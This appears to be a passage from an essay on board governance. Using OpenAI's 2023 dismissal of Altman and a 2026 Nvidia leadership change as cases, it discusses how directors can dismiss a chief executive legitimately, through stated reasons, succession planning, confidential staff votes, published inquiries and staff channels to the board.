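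By these tests, the 2023 settlement was lawful but only weakly legitimate. The old directors agreed to it, and Altman accepted an investigation. But the staff had made their demand publicly, without the evidence and with money at stake. A thorough and public investigation could have made up for some of this afterwards.

### Remedies and their costs

Before dismissing anyone, a board can prepare a statement of its reasons, with examples that do not identify its witnesses. OpenAI's directors could also have asked the complaining executives to go on the record. Some might have refused, but the directors would have learned how little support they could count on. A detailed statement carries legal risk, and a weak example may discredit the stronger ones. Directors can reduce these risks by explaining, before any dispute, what would lead them to dismiss a chief executive or let the company fail.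 Casey Newton, who wrote Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, had once asked Toner a question that suggested she might be able to shut OpenAI down. She did not answer. Employees who had heard the board's reasoning beforehand might have been less shocked by it in November.

Talking to senior staff early gives a board a better idea of who will stay, but it risks alerting the leader. If each executive has an independent 10 percent chance of warning the leader, the chance that nobody does is about 59 percent with five executives and about 35 percent with ten. Directors should therefore speak to very few people, shortly before the announcement, starting with those whose departure would do the most damage. This is awkward when those executives are also the leader's closest friends.

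One of those conversations should settle who will take over. OpenAI's directors picked Murati to replace Altman, but she wanted him to stay, so they had no real successor. If a board chooses someone years in advance, a leader who sees the successor as a rival may drive that person out. The board can reduce this risk by keeping two or three executives ready to take over.

The chip designer Nvidia used some of these methods in November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang. The directors announced an independent investigation on 8 November and named outside lawyers two days later. Huang resigned on 11 November, and the long-serving chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason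 for his resignation. Outlook India's *After Jensen Huang's Exit, Who Holds The Reins At Nvidia?* (2026) notes that six of the 11 directors could have dismissed him without cause.

The preparations did not prevent losses for shareholders. The shares fell by as much as 19 percent in less than a week, though the reports about Huang may have caused much of that. Nvidia is also an easier case than OpenAI because Huang resigned, so employees had no dismissal to reverse.

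Directors would learn more from a confidential staff vote, run by an outside firm, than from a public letter. The firm could ask each person how many colleagues would have to leave before they left too. Suppose that at a company of 770 people, 100 would leave whatever happened, 600 would leave if at least 400 others did, and 70 would never leave. The company could then lose either 100 people or 700. The directors would know they had to keep initial departures below 400, perhaps by promising to protect pay and shares.

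People could lie, though, because they would give up nothing by voting. Someone who badly wanted the leader back would have a reason to claim they were ready to leave first. The vote would also take several days, during which the leader could campaign. The directors should make clear that the vote is advisory. Otherwise they would hand employees the decision, and people outside the company would still have no vote.

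An independent inquiry with a published report can do more for legitimacy than any other remedy, because it lets outsiders judge both the leader and the board. In an article that The Decoder summarizes, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not explained how its investigators concluded that dismissing Altman had been unnecessary. But inquiries are slow, and witnesses may be less candid if they expect their words to be published, so investigators can publish their findings without naming witnesses. Before it knows the findings, the board should commit to publishing them, because people who dislike them will otherwise find reasons to keep them private.

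A direct channel from staff to directors can uncover problems before anyone needs to dismiss the leader. It also lets employees bypass their managers, who may resent it, and brings the directors petty or malicious complaints. The directors need to know enough to tell these from real problems. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) explains that he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board to help its Safety and Security Committee oversee risks. He is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, so he should be able to follow a technical warning. He wrote that the public should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

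Directors will hear little from employees who think it is dangerous to talk to the board. Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni had been discussing industry-wide safety commitments with board members and top executives before OpenAI dismissed him. They also mention rumours that OpenAI suspected them of sharing a board-level memo, and say nobody at the company ever asked them about it. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. Whichever side is right, current employees need written rules on what they may tell a director, and an assurance that someone outside management will review the dismissal of anyone who has spoken to one.
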